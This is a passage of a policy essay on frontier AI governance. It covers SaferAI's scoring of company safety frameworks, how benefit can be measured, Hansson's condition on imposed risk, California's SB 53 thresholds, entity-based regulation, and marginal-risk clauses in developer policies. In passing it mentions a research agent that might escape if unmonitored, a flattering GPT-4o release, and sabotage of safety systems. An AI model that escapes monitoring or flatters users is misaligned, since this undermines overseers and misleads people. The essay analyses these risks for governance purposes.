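*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies for the organisation SaferAI in December 2025. Its 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process.

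Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was avoidable. Such a company would have scored lowest in risk analysis and evaluation, at 39%.

All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without conditions an outsider could measure. Several companies measured their risk relative to competitors. Koessler and colleagues had warned about this a year earlier, because each company could then justify reckless behavior by saying the others would do the same.

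The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do. The criteria follow a scheme that Campos, one of the paper's authors, had helped propose. A company could reasonably object that a precise number would be false precision. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all issued new versions since then, so the rankings are out of date. Some of the vagueness remains, for instance in Anthropic's current recommendations for the industry, which still depend on the word "significantly".

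California's SB 53 makes this more important, because a large developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. It is much harder to prove that a company has broken a promise to act "as appropriate" than a promise to keep a probability below a stated number, so the law may reward vague drafting unless regulators also require measurable limits.

### Evidence of benefit

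Benefit is the least well measured of the three, although medical regulators have shown that it can be measured. Under EU law, the clinical benefit of a device has to be a measurable outcome that matters to patients. The manufacturer must name the outcome in a plan, collect clinical data on it and keep collecting data after the device goes on sale. For implants and the highest-risk devices, it generally has to run a study on patients. Manufacturers pay for much of this evidence and have an interest in the results, so rules about method and independent checking are needed to protect against bias.

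AI companies mostly offer revenue, usage and productivity figures as evidence of benefit. According to Koessler and colleagues, maritime regulators once used revenue to estimate how much benefit could justify a death. They compared aviation's revenue with its fatalities, then applied the ratio to ships. If an industry earned $500 billion a year and had 500 deaths, the ratio would be $1 billion per death, and a shipping business that earned $20 billion would be allowed 20 deaths. A company that doubled its prices and kept its customers would be allowed twice as many deaths without helping anyone more. Revenue also leaves out people who use a free product and people who are hurt without using it.

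Usage figures include free users, but they don't show whether the system makes those users better off. For example, the users who tested the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 liked it.

Productivity is closer to real benefit, but the easy measures exaggerate it. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR calculates that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents made researchers more than twice as productive. More code doesn't necessarily mean proportionally more research. In a separate METR study, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed automated tests.

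Self-reports are unreliable too. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the 19% slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools, but programmers may still misjudge how much AI helps them. Such trials have become harder to run. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on each task a poor measure.

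A seller's forecast is weaker evidence than any of these. The seller chooses which benefits to forecast, profits at once if people believe the forecast, and seldom faces a penalty if the benefit never arrives. The forecast often concerns a model that doesn't exist yet, so nobody can test it before the decision to build. But sellers know their products well, and what they report against their own interest deserves more trust. For example, OpenAI recently stated that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tests.

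An independent evaluator would need a comparison group that uses the best existing alternative, an outcome chosen before the results are in, and a count of harms, including those to people who aren't users. The evaluator would also need access to the developer's data and the right to publish unfavorable findings.

Small benefits take a lot of data to confirm. Suppose 1% of emergency patients die and a triage tool would reduce this to 0.9%. A trial would need about 148,000 patients in each group. A hospital that sees 50,000 a year would take six years, during which the supplier would have replaced the model many times. Thirty such hospitals could finish in under three months, if they were similar enough to pool. A single hospital could instead measure something more common, such as how long seriously ill patients wait for a doctor, provided there is already good evidence that shorter waits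 save lives.

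## Who gains, who is exposed and who pays

Ebers warns that a large total gain can hide a wrong to a few people. It can hide ordinary losses as well as violations of rights, and the losers may even be the majority. Suppose an AI service is worth $100 a year to each of its million customers, but also makes fraud easier, which costs ten million other people an expected $4 a year each. The customers gain $100 million and the others lose $40 million, so the service passes a cost-benefit test by $60 million, although it leaves ten times as many people worse off as better off. If each customer paid $40 a year to compensate the others, nobody would lose, but companies rarely arrange such payments.

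Some recent incidents were even more one-sided. The women and children whose photographs Grok altered gained nothing from the alterations, and Hugging Face gained nothing from the OpenAI test that led to the break-in.

### Hansson's condition

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that everyone has a right not to have others put them at risk, but that other considerations can override this right. He considers imposing a risk acceptable if it is part of an equitable practice of risk-taking that also benefits the person exposed.

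Without an exception, a right against imposed risk would forbid almost everything, since even driving to work endangers pedestrians. Steigleder makes a similar point in *Risk and Rights*, noting that such a right would drastically restrict people's freedom of action. Hansson's condition can allow driving because the people traffic endangers also benefit from ambulances, buses and deliveries. It would not allow a factory to pollute one district if all the profits went elsewhere, however large they were.

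The hospital's triage tool could meet the condition, because the patients it might rank wrongly are also the ones it helps get treated sooner. It would not meet the condition if it consistently ranked one ethnic group too low, because the practice would not be equitable. The research agent is less likely to meet it, because outsiders share the danger if the agent escapes but may get nothing from its work.

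The company could reply that AI research as a whole will bring everyone better medicine. The condition is weak here because almost any risk looks advantageous to everyone if the practice is defined broadly enough. A reasonable check is whether the company could remove the risk and still deliver the benefit. If future patients would benefit just as much with the agent monitored, their medicine can't justify leaving it unmonitored.

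Utilitarians, who judge actions by their total effect on everyone's welfare, object that the condition can forbid too much. Suppose a system would save 1,000 people a year and kill ten others who had no prospect of benefiting. Refusing it would protect the ten but let the 1,000 die. *Risk Ethics* calls it implausible to decide which probabilities of harm are acceptable without considering the benefits, which utilitarian theories weigh easily. It adds that nobody has found a credible way to derive the probability below which the right no longer applies.

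A utilitarian can also argue that people seldom know in advance whether a decision will help or hurt them, so a society that always chose the greater total benefit would leave most people better off over time. This is convincing when losses fall at random, but then Hansson's condition is probably met too. The utilitarian argument is much weaker when the same people lose repeatedly, which is where the two views differ most.

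### Sharing the bill

The contribution reading of "track benefit" is that those who gain more from AI should spend more on making it safe. In the economic model of care, a developer's gain is a poor guide to how many safeguards a system needs, though it may still be a fair guide to who should pay for shared safety work.

Suppose a government needs $111 million a year for independent tests of dangerous models, and three developers have annual revenues of $10 billion, $1 billion and $100 million. A 1% levy on revenue would raise $100 million, $10 million and $1 million, which covers the cost. If the government instead told each company to spend 1% of its revenue on its own safeguards, the smallest would spend $1 million even if its model were the most dangerous of the three.

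Revenue is only a rough measure of a company's gain, since a company can sell $1 billion of services at a loss, but accountants already measure revenue.

### California's two tests

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, uses revenue to decide which developers have the heavier duties. Under the law, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

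| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | Publish a short report on each new frontier model's intended uses and restrictions; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger; make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk; protect whistleblowers |
| Large frontier developers | All of the above; publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments; send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use; give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns |

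The law requires smaller developers to report dangerous incidents too, but its civil penalty applies only to large developers.

Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They also dropped a requirement that independent audits begin in 2030.

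Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* reports a worry that companies will stay just below one of the thresholds. This seems a minor problem for the revenue threshold, because few companies would turn away customers to avoid writing a safety framework, and counting affiliates' revenue makes it harder to get under the threshold by splitting a company in two. The compute threshold is easier to stay under, even unintentionally. By Anthropic's own count, most of its 2026 Claude models did. If the law counts operations the same way, its duties to publish model reports and report incidents don't cover those models, even if another model makes Anthropic a large frontier developer. The law only encourages developers to report incidents that involve smaller models.

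*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the companies' claims. The study calls the law a critical first step, but finds that California still needs to improve its ability to evaluate models, ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape the system for years.

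It is too early to judge whether $500 million is the right threshold. California's first annual summary of incidents isn't due until January 2027, along with recommendations on whether to change the definitions. The state may soon ask for more. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November it proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

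Two contributors to the Carnegie study have since joined companies with a stake in such laws. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went to Anthropic and Dean Ball went to OpenAI.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Before that move, Ball had co-written *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which would instead apply frontier rules to companies based on their spending, regardless of the size of any particular model. Its sample law covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one.

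Some writers compare AI companies to banks. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve it as a product. A failure in one department of a bank can make a safe account risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank. An AI company likewise creates dangers that no test of a single model would find. It might let a foreign state steal an important algorithm, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. It might also have a skilled agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model with that knowledge, which could be dangerous together.

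Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn against making a rule's coverage depend on dangerous abilities, because developers would then have a reason not to look for them. A rule for each new model has to define "new", which is difficult when companies constantly retrain and combine their models. Under their approach, a company could instead report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and report major decisions in between.

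The two approaches would treat these four invented developers differently:

| Developer | Largest training run | Revenue | AI research spending | SB 53 | $1 billion spending test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | 10²⁷ | $20 billion | $10 billion | All duties | Covered |
| Startup with no sales | 2 × 10²⁶ | None | $2 billion | Lighter duties | Covered |
| Efficient laboratory | 8 × 10²⁵ | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | None | Covered |
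| Small biology company | 10²⁴ | $5 million | $20 million | None | Not covered |

The spending test does better on the second and third rows. It covers a rich startup that has no customers yet, and a company can't escape it by training more efficiently unless its whole research budget falls. Companies might try to split their spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one.

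Neither test covers the small biology company. Ball and Ramakrishnan exclude specialised systems from their proposal, but they acknowledge a similar problem for general-purpose AI, which is that models well behind the frontier may one day help many people make biological weapons. If only a few companies made such models, a separate set of company rules might work. Otherwise, governments might consider strict limits on who can have powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international coordination. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour investing heavily in society's defences in that case, but say they "do not have any very good answer" to the wider problem.

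SB 53 has the same gap. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it conceded in its findings that their models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be needed.

The best reason to spare small companies is that a fixed cost hurts them more. A $2 million compliance bill is 0.01% of the established laboratory's revenue and 40% of the biology company's. That is a good reason to exempt the biology company from long reports, or to pay for its tests out of a levy on larger developers, but not to let the company skip safeguards. A small laboratory that grows Ebola virus needs the same containment as a large one, and a small company is less able to compensate people for a disaster.

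### When every developer adds only a little

A developer may argue that its model poses little marginal risk because its rivals already offer much the same thing. This argument can be sound, since a chatbot that repeats dangerous instructions from a library book may add little risk. SB 53 allows for this by excluding from catastrophic risk any information that is publicly available in substantially similar form. But the source must be something other than a foundation model, so a company can't claim the exclusion by pointing to a rival's chatbot.

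That limit is reasonable. Suppose five companies can each release a similar model that helps criminals. The first model released gives criminals most of the help they need, and each later one only gives them another set of filters to try to get past.

| Models available | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million |
| 1 | $600 million |
| 2 | $620 million |
| 3 | $640 million |
| 4 | $660 million |
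| 5 | $680 million |

Once all five models are available, each company can truthfully say that its own model adds only $20 million, given the other four. Those estimates total $100 million, but the five models together add $580 million, so the estimates leave out $480 million.

Now suppose each company could remove the dangerous help from its model for $50 million a year. A company acting alone would spend $50 million to prevent $20 million of harm, which would be a bad bargain. If all five acted, they would spend $250 million and prevent $580 million of harm. Marginal risk may therefore be the right measure for a company that can't influence the others, but it is the wrong measure for a regulator who can set a rule for all five. Dividing the $580 million equally would make each company responsible for $116 million, more than enough to justify the safeguard.

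A company would prove little by saying that nobody can find any effect of its model in the crime figures. Hansson (2004) explains why in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. If a chemical raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 people from 10% to 10.5%, it causes five more cases, but researchers can't distinguish the increase from chance. Hansson's rule of thumb is that studies of disease reliably detect only relative increases of about 10% or more. The fifth model in the example raises expected harm by only 3%, so an effect of $20 million a year could easily go unnoticed.

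Comparing new models with rivals' models also lets risk build up gradually. If each new model is 10% more dangerous than the best one already available, ten releases in a row raise the danger to 2.6 times its starting level. A fixed comparison prevents this. OpenAI measures some dangerous abilities against the tools available in 2021. For its novel weapons threshold, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

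### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic's policy makes it harder to use the argument from marginal risk, that a model adds little to the risk rivals have already created. The company promises to say when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small. If Anthropic relies on the argument while rating the whole industry's risk as high, it must analyze the benefits, compare its models' abilities and safeguards with those of its rivals, explain how the comparison affected its conclusion, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. In some cases, it also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

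These are useful obstacles, but Anthropic decides whether they apply. A company that rated the industry's risk as moderate would not have to do the extra analysis. The policy also defines marginal risk analysis in terms of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". In the example, no company acting alone can avoid the harm from the other four models, but the five could avoid it by acting together.

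Anthropic's other commitments about competitors apply mainly to models that cross its automated research threshold:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
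- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

One careless competitor with a comparable model would release Anthropic from both promises to delay, though Anthropic could still choose to pause. Williams and Freund explain that its original 2023 policy allowed weaker restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor heading recklessly towards an imminent global catastrophe. The next version also allowed them if any developer was passing, or about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

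Other companies have handled the problem differently. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and said its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Meta's first framework, also from 2025, tested whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model could pass simply because a rival had one like it. Its current framework tests for a substantial contribution instead, which is better because several models can each contribute substantially.

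OpenAI's promise to stay ahead of the rival is the firmest of these clauses, but it sets a minimum that falls whenever the rival's safeguards get worse. In the five-company example, OpenAI would also have to consider more than its own $20 million when judging overall risk. If each company compared only the harm with and without its own change, all five could weaken their safeguards in turn and each could call the increase in harm small.
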